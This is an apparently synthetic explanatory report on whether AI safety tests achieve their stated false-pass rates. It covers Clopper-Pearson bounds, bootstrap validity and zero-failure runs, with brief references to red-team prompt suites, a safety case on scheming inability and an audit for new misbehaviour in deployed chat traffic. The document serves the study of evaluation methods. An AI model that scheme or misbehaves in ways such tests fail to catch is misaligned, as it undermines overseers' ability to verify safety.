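# Checking Whether an AI Safety Test Achieves Its Claimed Error Rate

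## What a safety test with a stated error rate promises

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release to find out how often the systems do something harmful or forbidden, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon or deleting files without permission. In some of these tests, an evaluator runs the system on a number of trials, counts the failures and passes the system if the count is low enough. A dangerous system can pass by luck if it happens to behave well on the few hundred trials in the test. Statisticians therefore attach an error rate to the test, for example by claiming that an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing.

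That claim is a mathematical statement about a procedure, and it can be false. The formula may not suit the data, the trials may be too similar to one another, or the evaluator may have chosen the pass mark after seeing the results. Checking the claim means finding out how often the whole procedure passes systems it should stop, either by experiment or by calculation, which in the simplest case takes only a pocket calculator.

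### The test and its errors

A system's failure rate, p, is the probability that it fails on a trial drawn from the stated conditions of use. The evaluator cannot observe p directly and must infer it from the number of failures, k, in n trials. Before testing, someone must also choose a tolerance, τ, the failure rate at or above which the system counts as unacceptable. This is a policy choice because it depends on how much harm a failure does.

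The evaluator then sets up a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the system is unacceptable, meaning that p is at least τ. The system passes only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis, so passing requires evidence that the system is acceptable. If the null hypothesis were instead that the system is acceptable, a test of ten trials would pass almost any system, because ten trials rarely provide enough evidence to show that a system is dangerous.

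A false pass occurs when an unacceptable system passes the test. The nominal level, α, is the stated upper limit on the probability of a false pass. The actual false-pass rate for a given unacceptable system is the probability that it passes the test as the evaluator carries it out. The worst-case rate is the highest such probability across all unacceptable systems. The test achieves its claimed error rate if the worst-case rate is no higher than α.

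Suppose we test a chat model on 350 prompts, drawn independently from the requests users will type to it, with a tolerance of 1% and a nominal level of 5%. If the model's true failure rate is exactly 1%, it handles any one prompt safely with probability 0.99, and all 350 with probability 0.99³⁵⁰, about 3.0%. The probability of exactly one failure is 350 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁴⁹, about 10.5%. A rule that passes the model only if it has zero failures therefore has a false-pass rate of 3.0% here, which is within the 5% level, while a rule that also allows one failure has a rate of 13.5%, which is not. Models with higher failure rates pass less often (at 2%, the probability of zero failures is under 0.1%), so the false-pass rate is highest when the failure rate equals the tolerance. If a rule meets the 5% level there, it meets it for every unacceptable model.

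The evaluator asked for 5% and got 3.0% because failures come in whole numbers. No cutoff lies between "none" and "at most one", so the false-pass rate jumps from 3.0% to 13.5%. An evaluator could hit 5% exactly by randomly passing about 19% of models that have exactly one failure, but few people would want to defend a safety verdict decided by chance. In practice, the test's false-pass rate stays below the nominal 5%.

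How far the false-pass rate falls below 5% depends on n, the number of prompts. With 298 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁸, or just over 5%, of producing no failures, so no result could justify a pass. With 299 prompts the probability drops to 4.95%, which makes 299 the smallest test that any model can pass at this tolerance and level. From 299 to 472 prompts, the pass mark stays at zero failures and the false-pass rate falls to 0.9%. At 473 prompts the evaluator can allow one failure, and the rate rises to 4.98%.

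A test that never passes any system has a low error rate of this kind, so a test should also be judged by its power, the probability that it passes an acceptable system. In the running example, a model with p = 0.05%, a twentieth of the tolerance, passes 84% of the time. A model with p = 0.5% is also acceptable, since it fails half as often as the tolerance allows, but it passes only 17% of the time. Going from 472 to 473 prompts raises the first model's chance of passing from 79% to 98%, so a single extra trial can matter a good deal to a developer. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies systems that generate answers, check them and then decide whether to release one. It reports both how often a rule releases something on tasks where it should not and how often it releases on tasks where it could, because a rule that always abstains scores perfectly on the first measure but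 is useless.

### From a confidence bound to a pass mark

Evaluators often report an upper confidence bound alongside or instead of the verdict. This is a number U, computed from the data, that should be at or above the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. Its coverage is how often this actually happens over repeated datasets.

If the bound U has correct coverage, then passing the system only when U < τ is a valid test. Suppose the system is unacceptable, so that p ≥ τ. If it passes, then U < τ ≤ p, so the bound is below the true value. A bound with 95% coverage falls below the true value at most 5% of the time, so false passes happen at most 5% of the time. This holds for any method of computing U that has correct coverage, including the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data. If the coverage is wrong, there is no guarantee that false passes stay within 5%.

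The standard choice for independent trials with two outcomes is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. After k failures in n trials, the bound U is the largest failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least α. With no failures in 350 prompts, U solves (1 − U)³⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives 0.85%, below the 1% tolerance. With one failure, U is about 1.35%, above the tolerance. The bound and the hypothesis test always reach the same verdict.

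*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, gives a short proof that the coverage is right. If the true p is above U, the evaluator has seen a count so low that, at the true p, a count that low or lower has probability below α. Such counts occur with probability at most α, whatever p is. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to control policies trained by trial and error, emphasizes that the guarantee holds for every number of trials and every failure rate, provided the trials are independent and share one failure probability. The method is called "exact" because it uses the true distribution of the count instead of an approximation, not because the error rate equals 5%.

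Using an approximate bound can raise a test's false-pass rate above the stated one. The Wald interval, the textbook approximation, takes the observed failure rate and adds a margin based on the bell curve. With zero failures the margin is also zero, and *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid the interval. A model that behaved well on ten prompts would get an upper bound of 0% and pass, although a model with p = 1% gets through ten prompts without a failure about 90% of the time. The problem remains at 350 prompts. After one failure the one-sided Wald bound is 0.76%, so the test passes the model, and its false-pass rate is the 13.5% worked out above. An evaluator who claimed a 5% rate for that test would understate it by a factor of nearly three.

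A smaller mistake is to confuse one-sided bounds with two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval usually splits its 5% of misses equally between its two ends, so using its upper end amounts to a test at 2.5%. In the running example, the upper end is 1.05% even after a run with no failures, so no model could pass unless the evaluator used at least 368 prompts. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) computes two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals from 50 sampled conversations for each attack scenario. The lowest interval in its main results runs from 0 to 7.1%, which is what zero failures in 50 gives. That precision is useful for ranking models whose failure rates run to tens of percent, but the interval is far too wide to show that a rate is under 1%.

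### What public test suites can support

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite, assumed the same set of failure rates for all of them, and calculated the probability that a model with a given rate would produce no harmful output.

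A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 73.1% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench's 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and every suite except XSTest, which has 250, meets that requirement. The number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate, so it rises to about 30,000 at 0.01% and about 300,000 at 0.001%.

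These percentages are false-pass rates for an informal rule that many readers apply to a clean result, "no harm seen, therefore safe". The 73.1% figure for models with p = 0.1% does not carry over to a properly built test on 313 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1% and a level of 5%, the exact test would pass no model, not even one that the informal rule passes, because 313 prompts are too few for that tolerance. Even a clean run leaves an upper bound of about 0.95%.

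A clean run still supports a weaker statement. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% after zero failures in 520 prompts, and 0.14% after zero in 2,100. Kaur argues against dismissing such benchmarks and wants laboratories to publish the bound that their data justify. The arithmetic behind this advice is sound, but the eight suites measure different things. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows what bounds the suites' sizes would allow if their prompts were independent trials of the harm in question, but it doesn't measure how often any actual model fails.

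### The chance that a passed system is unacceptable

A 5% level means that an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing. People easily mistake this for a 5% limit on the chance that a system that has passed is unacceptable. The two chances can differ greatly, and the second depends on what proportion of the systems tested are unacceptable, which the test does not measure.

Suppose that in the running example p is 1% for unsafe candidates and 0.05% for safe ones. Unsafe candidates then pass 3.0% of the time and safe ones 84% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, about 3 of them pass, along with about 755 of the safe ones, so roughly 0.4% of the passed systems are unsafe. If 900 are unsafe, about 27 of them pass, along with about 84 of the 100 safe ones, so 24% of the passed systems are unsafe. The test meets its stated error rate in both cases.

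*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) measured the gap between the claimed and actual error rates of a working procedure. The procedure selects runs that look safe from a pool of recorded simulated-robot runs, to use as training data for a controller. A statistical test on 200 labelled runs then either certifies that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe (the tolerance) or declines to certify it. The test's nominal level is 10%. Because the simulator shows whether each run was actually safe, the researchers could redraw the labelled sample 2,000 times for each task and scoring model and count the false certificates.

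They counted in two ways. The unconditional rate is the share of all draws that end in a false certificate, and this is what their theorem limits to 10%. It stayed at or below 7.8% in every setting they tried. The conditional rate is the share of certificates that are false. It ran from 0% to 100%, as a few of their tasks show:

| Task | Draws ending in a certificate | Draws ending in a false certificate | Share of certificates that are false |
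|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.65 | 0.043 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.24 | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 1.00 |

HalfCheetah and PointGoal2 have the same unconditional rate of false certification, 4.7%, which is well within the promised limit. But a fifth of the certificates issued on HalfCheetah are false, compared with all of those issued on PointGoal2. Even the purest selections on PointGoal2 exceed the tolerance, so the procedure correctly withholds a certificate nearly every time, and the few it does issue result from chance variation in sampling.

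This procedure differs slightly from a test of one finished system because it tries several selections in turn and certifies data, not behaviour, but the lesson about rare passes still applies. Haroon and Fleming use it to bound the share of false certificates, which is at most the nominal level divided by the rate at which the procedure certifies. In the running example with 900 unsafe candidates in 1,000, about 11% of candidates pass, so the bound is 5% divided by 11%, or about 45%, against a true share of 24%. An evaluator with a single dataset has to estimate the pass rate. When Haroon and Fleming estimated it from the 200 labels, the bound held in all 24 of the settings where at least a tenth of draws produced a certificate, but failed in 15 of the 16 others. A more direct estimate of the chance of a false certificate, computed from the labels of the certified selection, did much worse.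 It averaged 4% when the real figure was 43%. Certificates appear when the sample looks cleaner than the pool, so an estimate from that same sample understates the chance that the certificate is false.

A safety test's stated error rate is its false-pass rate, the probability that an unsafe system passes, because an evaluator can compute this from the test's design alone and it holds whichever systems are tested. Estimating the probability that a system that passed is unsafe also requires a belief about how likely the candidates were to be unsafe before testing, and for new AI systems that belief will often be contested.

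### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3.0% figure follows from 0.99³⁵⁰ only if the 350 trials behave like independent draws at the failure rate that matters. This condition requires four assumptions.

The trials must represent the conditions that the claim is about, because a bound that is valid for the test prompts may not hold for the prompts users write. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, for example, defines its failure probability for one benchmark's way of generating tasks and does not present the result as a failure rate in deployment.

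The trials must also be independent. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before every run so that nothing carries over between trials. Prompts in a collection are seldom this independent, because their writers produce many variants of one idea. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 350 prompts were 35 families of ten near-copies, and that a model failed on all ten of a family or on none. The test would then have only 35 independent trials, and a model with p = 1% would pass it 70% of the time instead of 3.0%. Deciding what counts as a trial can also be difficult. Kaur cites the model card (a published description of a model and its tests) for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore bound the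 share of prompts that produce harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

Third, the grading must be correct. If a human or machine grader overlooks failures, the measured failure rate will be lower than the real one, and the test's guarantee will apply only to the measured rate. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* shows that relying on inferred feedback or learned evaluators can also make data points depend on each other. The proofs assume they don't, so a system can appear certified while it violates its constraints.

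Finally, the evaluator must fix the number of trials, the tolerance, the level, and the pass mark in advance, and commit to running only one test. An evaluator who may retry after a failure, or change the tolerance after seeing the count, is using a different procedure with a higher false-pass rate. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* again provides an example, with a decision rule sealed beforehand and a single test against a fixed threshold.

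### What laboratories stated in 2026

AI laboratories rarely published a false-pass rate for their release decisions in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks that the model refused in a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It also describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that a new model must pass before internal use, but its overview of them gives neither a pass mark nor an error rate. OpenAI added a note to the card a few days later, warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it summarised the alignment result in words, saying that the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model.

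Google DeepMind's framework permits external deployment only after the company has found its assessment of dangerous capabilities acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined one of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had contributed to the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same gap across the field, where guidance on using the results of risk analyses in safety cases remains underdeveloped.

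Even when a document gives a numerical rule, the rule may have no error rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a worked example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the threshold of 0.25. This comparison makes no allowance for luck. In the running example, the equivalent rule would pass any model with an observed failure rate under 1%, which means three failures or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 54% of the time. Older documents often omit even the counts. In nine public disclosures from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

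Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI, come closest to the missing statement in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They preregistered a binomial test with a total error budget of 5%. Their null hypothesis was that some new type of misbehaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of at least 0.00286%. They would reject it if no new type appeared ten or more times in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A type at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times on average and have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types brings the total error to 5%. The audit found no new types of misbehaviour.

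The reasoning is the same as with the 350 prompts, on a far larger scale, and it also depends on assumptions. Williams and colleagues had to assume that their audit never misses a type that occurs at least ten times, and their evidence for this is one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model. They also ran the test on conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4 was released, so it could check a forecast about the model but could not have stopped the release.

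## How the bootstrap sets a pass mark, and when it is valid

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies when each trial either fails or does not, and the evaluator wants the failure rate. Many safety tests measure something else, such as the average harm score that a grader gives to a model's answers, or a failure rate weighted by severity. Most such statistics have no exact formula for an upper confidence bound. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses computation instead. The evaluator treats the observed outcomes as the whole population, draws new samples from them, and measures how much the statistic varies across those samples.

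### The algorithm

The evaluator starts with n outcomes, a statistic for which higher values are worse, a tolerance τ and a nominal level α, and then takes these steps:

1. Draw n outcomes at random from the observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the statistic on this resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 B times, where B is often 1,000 or 2,000.
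4. Sort the B results and find the value that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed (95% of them if α is 5%). This is the upper bound U.
5. Pass the system if U is below τ.

This is the percentile bootstrap, the simplest version. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) points out that, for a plain failure rate, the number of failures in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n trials and failure probability k/n. If the model failed once in the running example of 350 prompts, about 92% of resamples contain two failures or fewer, and 98% contain three or fewer. U is therefore 3/350, or 0.86%, and the model passes at a tolerance of 1%. It would not pass under the exact bound, which was 1.35% for the same data.

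### What more computing can and cannot fix

U can differ from a correct bound because of two approximations. The first is using a finite number of resamples. After two failures in 350 prompts, 94.8% of all possible resamples contain four failures or fewer. That is just short of 95%, so the correct quantile is five failures and U is 1.43%. With B = 1,000, about four runs in ten would give 1.14% instead, because by chance at least 95% of the resamples drawn contain four failures or fewer. With B = 100,000, this happens in about one run in a thousand. More resamples therefore make this error rare, and for a plain failure rate the evaluator can avoid it entirely by calculating the quantile from the binomial distribution.

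If each recomputation takes a lot of compute, the evaluator can instead keep B small and widen the bound to compensate. The method in *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) measures the typical distance S between the resampled results and the original one, then adds a multiple of S to the original to get the bound. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom, so for a 95% bound it is 6.3 with one resample, 2.0 with five, and close to 1.6 with very many.

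The other approximation is to use the observed distribution in place of the true one. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, treats this replacement as the essential feature of the method, whatever form the simulation takes. The false-pass rate concerns models that fail on 1% or more of prompts, but after one failure in 350, the bootstrap simulates a model that fails on 0.29%. Drawing more resamples makes the simulation more precise but does not correct this mismatch.

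### The conditions for validity

Replacing the true distribution with the observed one does little harm in large samples if four conditions hold. The observed distribution must approach the true one as n grows, which it does when the trials are independent draws from a fixed source. The statistic must depend smoothly on the distribution, so that a small change in the data makes a roughly proportional change in the result. The distribution of the statistic's error, suitably scaled, must approach a continuous one, because a tiny mistake in estimating a distribution near a jump can move a quantile a long way. Finally, the resampling must copy the way the evaluator collected the data.

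Some natural statistics are not smooth. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines a statistic that picks the best of several averages from a randomised experiment. The ordinary bootstrap works if the true averages differ, but fails if two of them are equal, because a small change in the data can then switch which one is best. A safety test that reports the failure rate of the worst of several attack types has the same problem, and the evaluator will not know in advance whether the worst two types are tied.

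The condition on resampling matters whenever trials come in groups. An evaluator who runs 35 tasks ten times each and then resamples the 350 attempts one by one assumes that the attempts are independent. Resampling whole tasks (the cluster bootstrap) avoids this assumption, as does resampling tasks and then attempts within each task (the hierarchical bootstrap). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared the two in simulations of texts grouped by author. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

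Let F be the true distribution of outcomes and F̂ the observed distribution. Let θ(F) be the quantity of interest, which is p if the statistic is the failure rate. Let Gₙ(x, F) be the probability that √n(θ(F̂) − θ(F)) is at most x when the data come from F. The bootstrap estimates Gₙ(x, F) by Gₙ(x, F̂). In Horowitz's definition, the bootstrap is consistent if the largest gap over all x between Gₙ(x, F̂) and the limiting distribution G∞(x, F) shrinks to zero in probability as n grows.

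*A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) sets out the usual proof, which requires two conditions. The first is that √n(F̂ − F) and its resampled counterpart converge to the same Gaussian limit. The second is that θ is Hadamard differentiable at F, meaning that there is a continuous linear map θ′ such that [θ(F + t·hₜ) − θ(F)]/t approaches θ′(h) whenever t shrinks to zero and hₜ approaches h. The best-of-several statistic fails the second condition at a tie because its derivative there is not linear. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that in the standard case, where the underlying estimate has a Gaussian limit, the bootstrap is consistent only for statistics that are fully differentiable in this sense.

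Horowitz cites a theorem by Enno Mammen that the bootstrap consistently estimates the distribution of an average if and only if the average, suitably scaled, converges to the bell curve. An evaluator therefore still needs this convergence after switching to the bootstrap because a count of rare failures looks nothing like a bell curve.

### Validity for every unacceptable system at once

Consistency concerns one fixed distribution while n grows. In terms of false passes, it supports the statement that, for each unacceptable system, the probability of a pass eventually falls to α or below. Statisticians call this pointwise validity. How large n has to be may depend on the system, and the evaluator has one n and does not know which system is on the bench. A claim about the worst-case false-pass rate needs uniform validity, in which the highest probability of a pass over the whole null hypothesis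 falls to α or below:

- pointwise: for each F with θ(F) ≥ τ, lim sup P_F(pass) ≤ α;
- uniform: lim sup of [the supremum of P_F(pass) over all F with θ(F) ≥ τ] ≤ α.

(Both limits are taken as n grows, and P_F is the probability when the data come from F.)

Suppose the test measures the damage an AI agent does, and the tolerance is an average of $1 per task. One unacceptable agent does $10,000 of damage on one task in 10,000 and none on the rest. In a test of 350 tasks, it has a 97% chance of doing no damage. Every resample is then free of damage too, so U is zero and the agent passes. With a million tasks, the evaluator would see about 100 damaging ones, and the bootstrap would work tolerably well for this agent. But an agent that does $100 million of damage on one task in 100 million, and none on the rest, would pass the same million-task test 99% of the time. The number of tasks needed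 therefore depends on the agent, and no fixed number is enough for every agent.

*On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap* (Romano and Shaikh, 2012) shows that the same thing happens with a plain pass/fail rate. For any n, some failure rates are so low that a run will almost certainly have no failures. The bootstrap bound is then zero, which is below the true rate, so the bound is almost always wrong for those rates. The worst-case coverage is therefore zero however large n is. The bootstrap is uniformly valid if the true rate is known to stay some fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

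A fixed tolerance of 1% keeps rates near zero out of the null hypothesis, and the false-pass rate of the bootstrap test approaches 5% as n grows. The improvement comes from the growth of nτ, the number of failures expected from a model exactly at the tolerance, which is only 3.5 in the running example. An evaluator who can run ten times as many trials will often want to use them to support a tolerance ten times stricter, which leaves nτ unchanged. If the tolerance keeps shrinking in proportion as n grows, the distribution of the number of failures never approaches a bell curve, and by Mammen's theorem the bootstrap never becomes valid.

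For averages such as the damage per task, Romano and Shaikh prove that a studentized bootstrap, described below, is uniformly valid under one restriction. Roughly, all the distributions under consideration must share a common limit on how much of the variance comes from rare extreme outcomes. The damaging agents above violate this restriction. The evaluator has to defend it with knowledge from outside the test, because a sample of 350 tends to miss rare extremes.

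A useful method can guarantee 95% coverage of the true average only if the possible distributions of outcomes are restricted. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, recalls a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage that applies when outcomes could follow almost any distribution. A method that covers the true average at least 95% of the time for all of those distributions must also cover every other value at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless. If each outcome has known limits, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, some methods guarantee coverage at every sample size, but Owen notes that their intervals are much wider than the approximate ones.

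Even uniform validity only describes the limit as n grows. It implies that the worst-case false-pass rate is within, say, one percentage point of α once n is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large n must be.

### What the different versions correct

Statisticians have improved on the percentile bootstrap in several ways, and they compare the versions by how fast the coverage error shrinks as n grows. A pass mark depends on a one-sided bound, so the one-sided rates are the relevant ones. Published rates are often for two-sided intervals and look better, because part of the error at one end cancels part of the error at the other. He and colleagues give the following rates for statistics that are smooth functions of averages:

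| Version | What it corrects | One-sided error shrinks like | Computations of the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Nothing | 1/√n | B |
| BCa | Bias and skewness | 1/n | B + n |
| Studentized | Skewness and the uncertainty in the estimated spread | 1/n | B, or B times a second large number if there is no formula for the standard error |
| Studentized cheap | The same as studentized | 1/n | About 6B, with five inner resamples |

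At n = 350, 1/√n is about 0.053 and 1/n is about 0.003. The actual errors are these values multiplied by constants that depend on the data, but the difference is large enough to justify some extra work to get the 1/n rate.

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It uses the same resamples as the percentile method and reads off a different quantile. The bias term, z₀, depends on the share of resampled results that fall below the original one, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration term, a, measures skewness, which the evaluator estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. With z the usual 95% point of the bell curve, 1.645, and Φ the bell curve's cumulative probability, the method takes the quantile at

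Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

in place of 95%. If z₀ is 0.1 and a is 0.05, for instance, that is the 97.8% quantile, which gives a higher and more cautious bound.

In the studentized bootstrap, also called the bootstrap-t, the evaluator computes a ratio t\* for each resample, which is the difference between the resampled statistic and the original divided by the resample's own standard error. The upper bound is the original statistic minus its standard error times the α quantile of t\*, which is usually negative. Harm scores are often skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. A resample that omits the high ones has a low average and a small standard error, so its t\* is very negative, which raises the bound. Horowitz explains that the faster rate arises because the ratio has the same limiting distribution, the standard bell curve, whatever the data. Replacing F by F̂ therefore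 does not affect the main term. It affects only a correction of size 1/√n, which the evaluator estimates with a relative error of size 1/√n, so the remaining error is of size 1/n.

The studentized version usually needs a formula for the standard error. Without one, the evaluator must draw further resamples from each resample, so a thousand outer draws with a thousand inner draws each would take a million computations. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a few inner draws are enough to keep the 1/n rate. They recommend three to five, though this makes the interval somewhat wider.

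In small samples the differences are large. Owen drew 10,000 samples of ten observations from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and computed two-sided 95% intervals for the mean. The BCa intervals covered the true mean 87.7% of the time, the ordinary Student's t intervals 90.0% and the studentized bootstrap intervals 94.2%. The studentized intervals were also 60% longer on average than the BCa ones, and a longer interval makes a safety test fail more systems that are in fact acceptable. The percentile method tends to do even worse than BCa. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that it "badly under-covers in small samples", and it was among the least accurate methods in Anglin's simulations. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa had significantly higher coverage than the percentile method in all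 99 combinations of metric and sample size compared.

These rankings are a poor guide for pass/fail data. The proofs of the 1/n rates require Cramér's condition, which excludes data confined to evenly spaced values, such as 0 and 1. Owen notes that the known result for such data is an error of order 1/√n. The studentized bootstrap can also give an infinite upper bound. If the model fails once in 350 prompts, 37% of resamples contain no failures, so their standard error is zero and their t\* is minus infinity. The upper bound is infinite because this happens in more than 5% of resamples. If the run has no failures, the studentized and percentile bounds are both zero, because there is no variation to resample.

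Anglin's remedy is to add one or two invented successes, and the same number of invented failures, before resampling. In the running example, adding one of each gives a bound of 0.85% after a clean run, nearly identical to the exact one, and 1.42% after one failure. The resulting test passes only models with a clean run, as the exact test does. But after a clean run the bound comes entirely from the invented failure, and an evaluator with simple pass/fail data might as well use the exact bound. Anglin recommends the adjustment mainly for statistics that have no exact bound, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's misses and false alarms.

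### Drawing fewer than n outcomes

When a statistic is not smooth enough for the ordinary bootstrap, the evaluator can use the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws samples of m outcomes, fewer than the n observed. The version that draws without replacement is also called subsampling. Horowitz explains that subsampling has an advantage because its m outcomes are a genuine sample from the true distribution, whereas n outcomes drawn with replacement are a sample from the observed distribution.

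Ordinary resampling and subsampling differ when the highest observed harm score is used to estimate the highest possible one. An ordinary resample contains the highest observed score about 63% of the time, and its maximum then equals the observed maximum. If the scores are continuous, the observed maximum has zero probability of equalling the highest possible score, so ordinary resampling badly misrepresents the error. A subsample of m of the n scores contains the highest observed score with probability m/n, which is negligible if m is a small enough fraction of n.

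*moonboot* (Dalitz and Lögler, 2024), a paper on a software package for these methods, sets out the conditions for subsampling. The statistic's error, multiplied by some factor that grows with n, must have a limiting distribution. The subsample size m must grow without limit while m/n shrinks to zero. The statistic need not be smooth. Drawing with replacement requires further restrictions on the statistic.

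Working under these weaker conditions reduces accuracy. According to Horowitz, the error in the estimated distribution is of order n^(−1/3) for subsampling, compared with n^(−1/2) or better for the ordinary bootstrap when it works. At n = 350 those are 0.14 and 0.05, again before the constants. For quantiles such as the median, Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median*, find an error of order 1/√m, so the accuracy depends on m, the smaller resample size. They also construct a distribution with such heavy tails that the estimated variance of the median grows without limit.

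The evaluator also has to choose a scaling factor and the subsample size m. The scaling factor converts the variation at size m into variation at size n. It is √n for an average but n for the maximum of evenly spread scores, and the evaluator may not know it for an unfamiliar statistic. Dalitz and Lögler tried estimating the exponent from the data. For a rank correlation whose true exponent is 0.5, they got 0.18 or 0.49 at n = 100, depending on which subsample sizes they used for the estimate. One published rule for choosing m gave coverage of only about 70% for one of the statistics they tested, even in large samples. For an ordinary average, subsampling matched the standard bootstrap only when n was about 2,000 or more and m happened to be a good choice.

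Subsampling can also fail. Dalitz and Lögler applied it to a deliberately absurd estimate of an average, which uses only the first observation. The data lay between 0 and 1 with a true mean of 0.75, and the nominal 95% interval covered the mean about 52% of the time. The interval extends a fixed distance on either side of a point set by the first observation, so it contains 0.75 only if that observation lies between about 0.52 and 0.87, which happens 52% of the time. More data do not help, because the estimate never gets closer to the true mean, which violates the method's conditions. The example shows that the software can return a 95% interval for an estimate to which the theory does not apply, but it is not evidence against subsampling for suitable statistics. The package issues a warning if the estimated scaling factor barely grows with n, as it does here.

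Subsampling doesn't make a test of rare failures valid either. Romano and Shaikh prove that it is uniformly valid only if the statistic's scaled error has nearly the same distribution at the subsample size m as at the full sample size n, for every system under consideration. A model that fails on 1% of prompts produces an average of 3.5 failures in 350 prompts but 0.19 in a subsample of 19, so the two distributions are very different. If the full run has no failures, every subsample has none too, and the upper bound is again zero.

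## Where bootstrap pass marks break down in safety testing

The bootstrap works well for an average over many ordinary outcomes, but safety tests seldom produce such data. Failures are rare, evaluators often run the same task many times, and the result that matters may be the worst score rather than the average. Under each of these conditions, a bootstrap pass mark can pass unacceptable systems far more often than its nominal level. For pass/fail data, the binomial distribution is enough to calculate how much more often.

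### Runs with no failures

If a run has no failures, every resample also has none, so the upper bound U is zero and the system passes at any tolerance. Drawing more resamples or using a different quantile doesn't change this.

Suppose a test has 50 prompts and a tolerance of 1%. A system with p = 1% completes all 50 without a failure with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. A single failure would put U at 3/50, or 6%, and the system would not pass, so the false-pass rate is 60.5%, twelve times the nominal 5%. Even a system that fails on 5% of prompts passes 7.7% of the time. The exact upper bound after 50 prompts without a failure is 5.8%, so the exact test would not pass any system with only 50 prompts.

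Other fields have long known about this problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning in medicine to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no complications does not show that a treatment carries no risk. Reliability engineers face the same problem with components that have never failed.

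Careful researchers still run into this problem. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies a way to correct a language model's decisions about when to use a tool by editing the model's internal activations. Such an edit can also break decisions that were right. Before the final evaluation, Li and Li set ten conditions, all of which an edit had to meet. One required the bootstrap 95% upper bound on the share of correct decisions broken to be at most 5%. On the model Qwen3-8B, the edit broke none of 211 correct decisions, so the bound was zero and the edit met the condition. Li and Li acknowledge that any run without a break would meet it, however small the run.

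The exact upper bound for 0 breaks in 211 decisions is 1.41%, so using a sound bound would not have changed the gate's verdict. The more serious weakness is that only six of those decisions tested the edit, because the method edits the model's activations only when a detector fires. The other 205 stayed correct because the edit was never applied. For the six edited decisions, the exact upper bound on the breakage rate is 39.3%, and an edit that breaks a fifth of the decisions it is applied to would break none of the six 26% of the time.

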